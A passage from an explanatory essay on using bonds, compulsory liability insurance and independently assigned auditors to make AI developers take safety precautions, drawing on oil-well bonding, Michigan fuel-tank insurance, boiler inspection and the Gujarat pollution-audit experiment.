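Cash deposits are the most expensive form of bond. Arscott (2025), who opposed higher bonds on behalf of an association of New Mexico oil producers in *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D*, pointed out that money tied up in a deposit can cost a small operator 10% a year or more. The operator also has to pay for plugging before it gets the deposit back, so it needs about twice as much cash. At that 10% rate, a deposit of 60 in the example above would cost the firm 6 a year, twelve times the cost of the care it is meant to encourage.

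A surety bond avoids this cost, but small firms may struggle to get one. In 2003, supporters of looser rules in Texas argued that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. Boomhower accepts that a bond requirement can exclude firms that ought to stay in business. A surety must recover the cost of assessing each firm, so it charges more than the losses it expects, and the extra charge can put a safe but barely profitable firm out of business.

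Regulators can reduce the burden by requiring larger bonds only when the risk is high, but a well's risk changes as it ages. New Mexico proposed a bond of $150,000 for each inactive or barely producing well. If such wells made up more than 15% of an operator's total, all of its wells would need a $150,000 bond each. In Arscott's example, an operator with ten wells, one of them inactive, needs $400,000 in bonds. If a second well becomes inactive or barely produces, the requirement rises to $1.5 million. He expects operators to try hard to stay under the threshold, for instance by plugging wells that could still produce. New Mexico has since set the bond at $150,000 for the wells most at risk of abandonment, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) by the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigned for the change.

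An AI regulator would face a similar problem if it required a larger bond whenever an update made a model more capable. The bond would keep up with the developer's changing condition, but the developer would have a reason to describe major updates as minor.

### Why bonds are often too low

*Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with the cost of plugging orphan wells in 13 American states and found that the required bonds did not cover the average cost in 11 of them. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026), the government raised minimum bonds for wells on federal land in 2024 for the first time in over 60 years, but a proposal from June 2026 could reverse the increase.

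Arscott argues that a bond below the cost of plugging can be sensible, because an operator that abandons a well also risks fines and the loss of its permission to operate, which is often worth far more than the bond. He notes that operators do about 95% of plugging in New Mexico themselves. This argument is persuasive for a company that expects to stay in business for decades, but much less so for one with a few nearly depleted wells and no future income to protect. Arscott also reports that New Mexico has rarely tried to make operators forfeit their bonds, and a bond of any size does little if operators expect to get it back regardless.

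A company can also avoid the cost of plugging its old wells by selling them to a weaker firm. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had not changed hands. Wells that went from large firms to small ones were about 9 points less likely to be plugged than wells that stayed with large firms. Some of these sales probably have an innocent explanation, since small firms can have lower costs and keep a weak well producing for longer. In the Resources Radio episode *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage discussed requiring adequate bonds from the start of a well's life, when the well still earns enough to pay for them.

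An AI developer could try the same thing by moving a risky model into a subsidiary with little money, or by licensing it to a small company. A bond that stayed with the model, whoever operated it, would make this less attractive.

### What an AI developer could post

Published proposals for AI have focused on catastrophe bonds, which work differently from the bonds in Texas. Investors put up money in return for high interest. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money goes to pay claims. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that large AI incidents may lead to a market in such bonds. Trout and colleagues include them among several ways to cover AI catastrophes, alongside a government guarantee and an insurer owned jointly by the developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI.

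A catastrophe bond puts investors' money at risk, so it makes a developer more careful only if investors charge careless developers more. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could do this without help, because AI companies know much more about the risk than anyone else. Somebody would still have to assess the developer, so the bonds could not replace audits. Catastrophe bonds are also expensive, and make up only about 0.5% of cyber insurance coverage. Tomei and colleagues add that the event that triggers payment may not match the actual losses.

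Trout and colleagues name no frontier developer that has posted this kind of security in their survey of ways to cover AI catastrophes. The table compares catastrophe bonds with four other options, adapted from lending, oil regulation and executive pay. The terms are illustrative.

| Security | Event that triggers forfeiture | Who decides | How the developer could influence the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
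| Cash in escrow, held by a third party | Breach of a stated duty, such as releasing a model before agreed tests | A regulator or arbitrator | It keeps the test records and can dispute the finding in court |
| Surety bond | The same breach, or harm the developer fails to pay for | A regulator makes the claim, and the surety can contest it | It can withhold facts from both, and the surety also gains if the claim fails |
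| Catastrophe bond | Losses above a set amount from a defined type of AI disaster | An independent agent named in the contract | It has little control over total losses, but may hold the evidence of what caused them |
| Executives' deferred pay or shares | A serious safety breach that comes to light within five years | The board or an outside trustee | Executives control much of what the board sees |
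| Access to computing power, or the right to deploy models | A failed inspection or an unreported incident | A regulator or the company that supplies the computers | It can prepare for announced inspections, and the supplier loses a customer by enforcing the rule |

Escrow is simple and certain, but it ties up money. A developer that could earn 10% a year elsewhere would forgo $100 million a year by keeping $1 billion in escrow that earned nothing. Deferring executives' pay costs less and affects the people who make the decisions, even if the company goes bankrupt. A board of the executives' allies should not decide whether they lose that pay.

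The right to deploy models resembles an oil company's permission to operate. A careful start-up with little cash could pledge this right as collateral as easily as a large company could. The threat of losing the right is weaker against a developer that is already failing, and a regulator may hesitate to revoke it if hospitals and other customers depend on the model.

To get a developer to report a theft of its model's weights, a regulator would have to penalize a concealed theft more heavily than a reported one. If a reported theft costs the developer $100 million and a concealed one has a 30% chance of being discovered, the penalty for a concealed theft has to exceed $333 million. A regulator could also reduce the penalty for developers that report promptly, but removing it entirely would mean the bond no longer encouraged them to prevent thefts.

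### Harm larger than any bond

One objection to bonds is that no developer could post enough to cover a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars. The objection is right about compensation, since a bond of a few billion dollars would leave most victims unpaid.

A bond can still change what the developer does. In the example at the start of this section, the firm takes care once it has more than 50 at stake. That threshold is the cost of care, 0.5, divided by the reduction in the chance of an accident, 1%. It does not depend on the size of the harm, so a stake of just over 50 would still be enough if the accident did 10,000 of harm instead of 100.

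But the stake has to be very large if the disaster is rare and the precaution is expensive. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The developer would need more than $100 billion at stake for the precaution to pay for itself. If the precaution cost $500,000 a year, just over $5 billion would be enough. A partial bond therefore encourages cheap precautions but may not encourage expensive ones, even when their benefit to society well exceeds their cost.

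A regulator can make a small bond more effective by tying it to the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping an agreed safety test, and auditors would catch it half the time. If the developer forfeited its bond when caught, a bond of just over $20 million would make skipping the test unprofitable on average, however large the possible disaster. If auditors caught nine cases in ten, just over $11 million would be enough.

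This approach protects only against failures listed in the agreement. A developer could pass every agreed test and still release a model with a danger that nobody had looked for. A developer that forfeits its bond if the model causes harm has a reason to look for such dangers. If it forfeits the bond only for ignoring dangers it knows about, it may choose not to look for others.

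## Liability insurance for AI developers

A developer that posts a bond risks its own money. With liability insurance, the developer pays a premium and an insurer covers harm the developer causes to others, up to a limit. The insurer loses money if it misjudges the developer, so it has a reason to find out how careful the developer is. Weil (2026) argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this makes insurers better judges of AI developers than auditors the developers hire.

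The best evidence for this view comes from gas stations. Leaks from underground fuel tanks fell faster in Michigan than in neighbouring states after Michigan made tank owners buy private insurance. But those insurers could base their prices on a tank's age and material, and an average leak cost far less than the policy covered. AI insurers have little loss data, and the cover developers can buy is small compared with the worst harm they might cause.

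### How a choice of policies reveals risk

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, modeled how insurers compete for clients whose individual risk they cannot see. Each client knows whether it is high-risk or low-risk, but insurers know only how many there are of each. Insurers respond by offering one policy that covers the whole loss at a high price per dollar of cover, and another that covers only part of the loss at a low price per dollar. High-risk clients choose full cover because they are more likely to need it, and low-risk clients show that they are low-risk by agreeing to bear part of any loss themselves.

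In an invented example, every client has wealth of 100 and may lose 64. The chance of the loss is 0.5 for a high-risk client and 0.2 for a low-risk one. A client's utility, or satisfaction, is the square root of its wealth. An extra dollar matters more to a client that has less, so clients are willing to pay to avoid risk. Insurers care only about average profit, which competition drives to zero.

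If insurers could tell the clients apart, they would sell full cover to low-risk clients for 12.8 and to high-risk clients for 32. Because they can't, everyone would ask for the cheaper policy. With equal numbers of each kind, claims would average 22.4 per client and insurers would lose an average of 9.6 per client. Charging everyone 22.4 would not help, because low-risk clients would choose to go uninsured. Buying the policy would leave each of them with 77.6, but going uninsured is worth as much to them as having 84.6 for sure.

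Insurers can instead keep the low price but limit the cover. Let c be the amount the policy pays after a loss, at a premium of 0.2c. High-risk clients stay with full cover as long as the limited policy gives them no more utility:

0.5√(100 − 0.2c) + 0.5√(36 + 0.8c) ≤ √68

The largest c that satisfies this condition is about 9.2, or 14% of the loss. The table shows each policy's value to each client, measured as the guaranteed wealth the client would find equally good.

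| Policy | Premium | Cover | Value to low-risk client | Value to high-risk client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | 0 | 84.6 | 64 |
| Partial cover | 1.84 | 9.2 | 85.4 | 68 |
| Full cover | 32 | 64 | 68 | 68 |

The low-risk client gains only 0.8 from insurance, but would gain about 2.6 if insurers could see its risk and sell it full cover at a fair price. The high-risk client gains 4 in both cases. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that when insurers cannot tell the two apart, high-risk clients make low-risk ones worse off without gaining anything themselves.

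Like the choice of loans, this choice of policies can fail when few clients are high-risk. If less than about 13% of clients in the example are high-risk, a rival could profitably offer a single policy that both kinds prefer. That policy would not last either, because another insurer could attract the low-risk clients with slightly less cover at a lower price. An insurer that sold two policies and used the profit on one to subsidize the other could draw clients away from the original pair even if as many as 18% were high-risk.

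Insurers also have to know how much cover a client has in total. A high-risk client that bought the partial policy from seven companies would have full cover at the low-risk price.

Clients' choice of policy can sort them by risk even if they do not know their exact risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz imagine drivers who know that drinking causes accidents but not how strongly it affects them personally. The choice still sorts these drivers if their estimates are correct on average. An AI developer may likewise know only that it is riskier than its competitors. But as with a bond, its choice of policy cannot reveal a danger it does not suspect.

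An insurer could offer AI developers a choice of deductibles, meaning how much of each loss the developer pays itself. A careful developer would accept a large deductible in return for a lower premium. That choice is evidence of safety only if the developer can pay the deductible. Developers can't show they are safe by choosing a policy with a low upper limit, because a developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe would not bear the uncovered loss anyway. Partial cover also leaves victims unpaid if the developer goes bankrupt, so the insurer would have to pay them in full and then recover the deductible from the developer.

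### Do riskier clients buy more cover?

If clients sort themselves in this way, those with more cover should have more accidents. Chiappori (1999), in *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, stresses that this holds only among clients who look alike to the insurer, just as the prediction about collateral holds only among borrowers who look alike to a bank. Researchers therefore have to compare drivers who could buy the same policies from the insurer at the same prices.

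Even then, the comparison cannot show why cover and accidents go together. Risky drivers may choose more cover (adverse selection), or drivers with more cover may take less care (moral hazard). Both effects can also be hidden, because cautious people may buy more insurance and drive more carefully, just as a cautious AI developer might spend heavily on both insurance and safety.

Chiappori and Salanié (2000) applied this test to French drivers with less than three years' experience. After controlling for the characteristics that insurers could observe, they found no link between buying more cover and having more accidents. According to *Testing for Asymmetric Information and Learning*, a study of Korean car insurance, Chiappori and Salanié reached the same result with five statistical methods, three of which assumed no particular mathematical form. The likely explanation is that these drivers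 knew little about their own risk that insurers had not already priced.

Later studies did find that more cover went with more risk. *Asymmetric information in insurance*, by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, found this in another analysis of French data. Cohen (2003), in *Asymmetric Information and Learning*, found the same for car insurance, but only among customers with at least three years' driving experience when they joined their insurer. She attributes this to drivers learning how risky they are. That would also explain why the earlier French study found no link among beginners, who have had little time to learn.

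The Korean study points the other way. It found the strongest link among groups that included new customers and drivers with less than three years' experience, although the difference in claims was small. So it remains uncertain whether experience teaches drivers more about their own risk than their insurers know. If Cohen is right, a menu of policies would reveal little about a developer that has just built an unfamiliar kind of model, since the developer would be like a new driver.

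### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Insurers can also assess clients directly and charge the riskier ones more. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studies what happened when one American state switched to this kind of insurance for underground fuel tanks.

Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Many owners were small gas stations, and cleaning up a serious leak could cost more than the station would ever earn. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to pay for leaks. Such funds typically charged about $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's condition, and drew most of their money from fuel taxes.

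Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, and Indiana's fund continued unchanged. State funds were so cheap that almost all owners used one where it existed, so the comparison between states is not skewed by careful owners choosing private insurance and careless ones avoiding it.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one company's yearly prices ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10% to 20% to the price. In 1997, one insurer refused to cover a system of unprotected steel tanks from 1975. Two others charged $3,800 and $5,610 for it, compared with $825 and $1,320 for a new system of the same size.

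These prices could lead an owner to replace tanks sooner. A station with three 25-year-old tanks saved about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them immediately instead of waiting a year. Yin and colleagues estimated that replacing them a year early cost about $2,700, which is less than the saving in premiums. An owner covered by a state fund faced the same cost but saved nothing on premiums.

The researchers used state records on about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks before and after the switch. They left out 1995 because the switch came in the middle of that year.

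| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference amounts to about 3,200 leaks prevented over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, the saving was about $400 million.

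That figure may be too high. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have been about 3.5 after the switch instead of 2.56. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from facilities that stayed open throughout the period. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100, while the rate at similar facilities in Illinois fell from 6.27 to 3.72. The other half came from facilities that closed. The two states lost about the same share of their facilities, but the ones that closed in Michigan had leaked more. Private insurance therefore seems to have made the remaining owners more careful and led some of the worst sites to close.

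Owners might also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because failing to report a suspected leak could bring a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground when an owner removed a tank. But they had no hard data on unreported leaks, and called for other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

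The state funds were also a form of insurance, but unlike private insurers, they did not charge more for dangerous tanks. An insurer that charged every AI developer the same premium would repeat that mistake, and could make developers less careful by covering losses they would otherwise pay.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work where fines fail because small firms have too few assets to pay them, and where safety rules fail because regulators do not check compliance.

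### How boiler insurers used inspection

An insurer can judge much of a tank's risk from its age and material, but some machines become dangerous through poor maintenance that no application form would reveal. In the nineteenth century, steam boilers often exploded and killed people nearby. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves, and returned at intervals while the policy lasted. If the owner did not make repairs, the company could refuse or withdraw cover.

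An insurer will pay for inspections that save more in claims than they cost. Suppose an explosion would cost it $50,000, and a $100 yearly inspection cuts the annual chance of an explosion from 1% to 0.5%. The inspection saves an average of $250 a year in claims, so the insurer pays for it. If the policy paid no more than $10,000, the inspection would save only $50 and the insurer would skip it, although an explosion would be just as deadly.

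Weil cites boiler insurance as a precedent for AI, along with aviation insurance, which requires airworthy aircraft and qualified pilots. But boiler inspectors know which faults cause explosions, and a boiler usually takes years to corrode. AI evaluators are still working out which test results predict harm, and a developer can change its model the day after an inspection.

### What AI insurance covers now

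Trout and colleagues report that most insurance against AI harm today comes from cyber, professional liability and general liability policies that insurers priced without considering AI. Insurers call this silent cover. It has the same weakness as the state fuel-tank funds, because a company's premium does not depend on how carefully it uses AI.

Insurers may also be too optimistic about their customers. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that insurers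 are too optimistic.

According to Trout and colleagues, AI agents are hard to insure partly because they differ in risk, which can lead to adverse selection. One company may use a model to draft emails that an employee checks, while another lets the same model make payments by itself. If both pay the same premium, the more careful company may decide not to buy insurance, leaving the insurer with the riskier one.

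To tell such companies apart, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask each customer about its safeguards, governance and knowledge of AI, have experts attack and test its systems, and use the scores in setting premiums. Cyber insurers already use similar tests, in which hired hackers try to break into a customer's network. Test scores can partly replace records of past losses, which go out of date quickly when AI systems change every few months.

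Some insurers have started to exclude AI losses from their ordinary policies. This ends the uncertainty over whether those policies cover such losses, but leaves businesses to bear the risk. Trout and colleagues themselves advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by the failure of a company that supplies the underlying model, because one fault could lead to claims from many customers at once. Rothschild and Stiglitz's model also leaves out such risks. It assumes that an insurer can spread losses over many clients, which it cannot do with a nuclear war or a plague.

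Specialist policies cover narrower risks. Weil notes that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that Lloyd's underwriters back policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, links insurance for AI agents to certification under the AIUC-1 standard, which combines a review of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents. This certification can help an insurer judge a company that uses an agent, but it is less informative about a frontier developer, whose main dangers may lie in unreleased models or the security of its weights.

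Frontier developers appear to have little insurance relative to the claims they could face. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, five times the higher estimate of OpenAI's cover.

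A developer that self-insures sets aside money to pay its own claims. This gives it a strong reason to avoid losses it can afford, but no insurer examines it. Outsiders can also infer little from the choice, because a developer might self-insure if it knows it is safe, if no insurer will cover it at an acceptable price, or if it expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it with or without insurance.

Trout and colleagues believe that businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, if insurers cooperate. They want a shared database of incidents, common policy wording, and standards that auditors can check. Insurers have cooperated in this way before, for example in the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong. The resulting changes in practice helped reduce deaths sharply. Pooled AI data would be less useful for estimating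 the risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

### The case for insurers over hired verifiers

Several American proposals would have governments license private organizations to verify AI developers' safety. Supporters argue that these verifiers would understand the technology better than a government agency and could update their standards faster than a legislature could. Competition among verifiers is supposed to improve their methods, and a verifier that was too lenient could lose its license.

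Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, which put similar pressure on the agencies. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government has the expertise to tell when a verifier has been too lenient. Weil argues that a government with that expertise would have much less reason to rely on private verifiers.

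Under one proposal, developers would have to buy liability insurance, and insurers would assess them. Insurers have a reason to price the risk accurately because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. Their money remains at risk for the whole policy, so they also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to demand that it fix problems. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. The insurance would have to be compulsory because a developer that could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one.

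Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified the safety of electrical products for more than a century. Weil thinks its history supports his own proposal. Fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but their customers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, so they want strict tests. But an AI model may harm people who never bought or used it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is a closer parallel. Car insurers fund it, and it rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, since insurers often pay for those injuries.

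Insurers can also be poor judges when they keep little of the risk. Many let a specialist agency select customers and set prices, and buy reinsurance to cover part of their losses. The person assessing a developer may then work for an agency that earns a commission on every policy but pays little if the developer causes harm. Weil's argument holds only if the assessor or their employer bears a substantial share of the claims.

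### Thin data and fast change

Weil argues that insurers have never waited for complete data, in reply to critics who doubt they can price AI risk with so little history. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses, and they sold cyber insurance while claims data was still accumulating. For AI, they can start with high prices and adjust them based on a model's computing power, test results and planned uses. Developers whose systems are hard to assess would pay more, which would encourage them to disclose more.

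Nuclear power, another of his examples, supports a more limited claim, because insurers agreed to price only a small part of the risk. They formed pools to cover reactors under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but this private cover was initially only $60 million per reactor. The government promised a further $500 million, and the law capped total liability. Cyber insurance is also a mixed example, since Trout and colleagues warn AI insurers against repeating the costly ambiguities in its early policies.

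Competition may take a long time to correct a bad price. Suppose the true chance of a major claim is 5% a year but an insurer assumes it is 1%. It has a 60% chance of going ten years without one. If it does, it will look more profitable than cautious rivals during that time and may take their customers. Such an insurer is also under pressure to be lenient, although it will eventually pay for its mistake if it stays in business.

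A surcharge for uncertainty also works only if developers can reduce the uncertainty. A developer that has not published its good test results can do so and earn a discount. If nobody knows how to test for a danger, careful and careless developers will pay the same surcharge, and some careful ones may be unable to afford it.

AI systems also change quickly. Weil proposes yearly policies that cover a developer's whole business, with a new assessment whenever the developer starts a major training run, releases a model's weights or finds abilities beyond those already tested. Small updates would fall under the insurer's routine monitoring. This arrangement suits a changing risk much better than a fixed price based on the developer's type.

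But the insurer has to learn about the change. Tank insurers could cancel a policy if an owner concealed an earlier leak, leaving the owner to pay for the clean-up. Cancelling an AI developer's policy after a disaster would leave the victims without compensation, and the threat of cancellation would not deter a developer that expected to go bankrupt anyway. The policy would need to pay victims even if the developer had concealed something, and give the insurer strong enough inspection rights to discover a hidden training run.

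### Who examines risks too large to insure

The hardest problem for Weil's proposal is that an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. A low limit, like a small bond, makes only cheap precautions worth paying for. If a $2 million yearly audit cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, an insurer with a $300 million limit would save only $150,000 a year in expected payouts and would not pay for the audit. The audit would save the insurer more than it costs only if the limit exceeded $4 billion.

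Weil accepts that insurers have no more at stake in such extreme cases than a paid auditor does. He would rely on them only for harm they can afford to cover, but he argues that precautions against such harm often reduce larger risks too. For instance, better security can prevent both a costly data breach and the theft of a dangerous model. His argument is persuasive for security and for containing models during tests, but less so for an expensive study of whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon, because that study may never prevent an ordinary claim.

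The premium also combines different risks. A developer with weak biological safeguards but few copyright disputes could pay less than a safer developer that faces many copyright lawsuits. Outsiders would learn little about safety from the premium unless insurers also published a separate assessment of each risk.

Weil suggests that if any frontier developer causes a catastrophe, all of them should pay part of the cost, under an arrangement similar to the one for American nuclear operators. This would make more money available to victims and give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, though competitors would need a way to check on each other without seeing trade secrets. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. Government could share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism insurance,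 where total payouts are limited to $100 billion a year.

Licensed verifiers have an advantage over insurers because their work does not depend on whether a danger is insurable. A regulator could require them to test for biological weapons risks even if no insurer would save money by doing so. It could also make them all use the same standard and publish their results, while insurers might prefer to keep their assessments secret from competitors. Verifiers would still have a conflict of interest unless someone other than the developer chose and paid them.

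Insurers' lack of AI expertise is a weaker objection because, as Weil points out, they can hire the same specialists that a verifier would. The dispute is then largely about who should employ the specialists and what happens to that employer if the specialists are wrong. For harm within the policy limit, an insurer that bears most of the loss is the better employer.

Above the limit, Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and add public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect. But deciding whether an assessment of an unprecedented danger was false or merely mistaken requires much of the independent technical expertise he hoped the government could do without.

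## Who chooses and pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat and the Illinois AI law

An auditor that misjudges a developer usually doesn't have to pay claims, as an insurer might, and if the developer hired it, it may lose next year's work by giving an unfavourable report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors hired by factories often reported illegal pollution as legal. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other experts repeat some of their measurements. False reports fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

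In July 2026, Illinois became the only American state to require large AI developers to have independent audits, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but developers will still choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

### How factories got the reports they wanted

Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories in heavily polluting industries had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

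The court tried to keep auditors honest. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any team that filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. A factory that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Even so, auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories that reported a payment said they paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review.

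Factories could look for an auditor who would approve them ("auditor shopping"), so auditors gained business by being known as lenient. Honest auditors also had higher costs, because they had to collect samples and pay a laboratory to analyse them.

### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed this type of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About nine in ten made textiles. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 randomly chosen factories under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

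- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

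Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors had not expected any check. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of factories had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% had readings above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

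If many factories had aimed to stay just under the limit to avoid the cost of cutting pollution further, the colleges would have found them there too. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very clean chimney.

Across eight air and water pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings at these factories were within legal limits, but auditors reported that 85% were. If auditors' errors all favoured the factories, about a third of the readings they reported as within the limits were really over them.

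The new system reduced the gap between auditors and colleges from 29 percentage points to about 5. By the same calculation, about one in twelve readings that auditors reported as legal was now false. Some auditors still appeared to be adjusting their figures. Of the particulate readings they reported, 39% were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' measurements.

The new system changed how the same firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to appear legal under the new one. A firm could be fairly honest at one factory and lenient at another, depending on who had chosen it, who was paying it and who might check its work.

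### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary) lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Allowing for a few extremely dirty factories under the old system reduces the overall difference to 0.14.

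The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which cut their pollution without necessarily reaching the limit. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of the factories in the study. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had rarely punished anyone.

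### Which change deserves the credit

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because factories under the new system received all the changes together. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer, which will hire it for another four years if its report is favourable and replace it if not. An honest but unfavourable report then costs the auditor $800,000. If a second team re-tests one audit in five and always detects a false report, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $4 million to make honesty more profitable. If a regulator assigns auditors at random, an auditor doesn't lose future work by giving an unfavourable report, so a much smaller penalty is enough, provided the developer isn't paying bribes. But if nobody re-tests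 anything, an assigned auditor can collect its fee without doing the work.

The Gujarat figures also suggest that higher pay alone would not have been enough to make auditors measure honestly. Taking proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making them up, but the new system paid only 21,000 rupees more than the old average fee. A typical auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing readings.

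Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling as factories cleaned up. When accuracy pay began, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend and to factories under the old system. This suggests accuracy pay made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, and something else may have changed at the start of the year. The evidence for repeat measurements is weaker. Auditors whose clients had recently been re-measured became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realized colleges might check those factories too.

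Making companies change auditors regularly is a common proposal in accounting. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported the idea when Congress reformed company auditing in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's old system limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same factory, and false reports were still common. A factory that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one.

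Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries, but the conflict of interest also arises outside Gujarat. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### What the Illinois law requires

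The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Its audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with a powerful model does not need an audit until its revenue passes that threshold.

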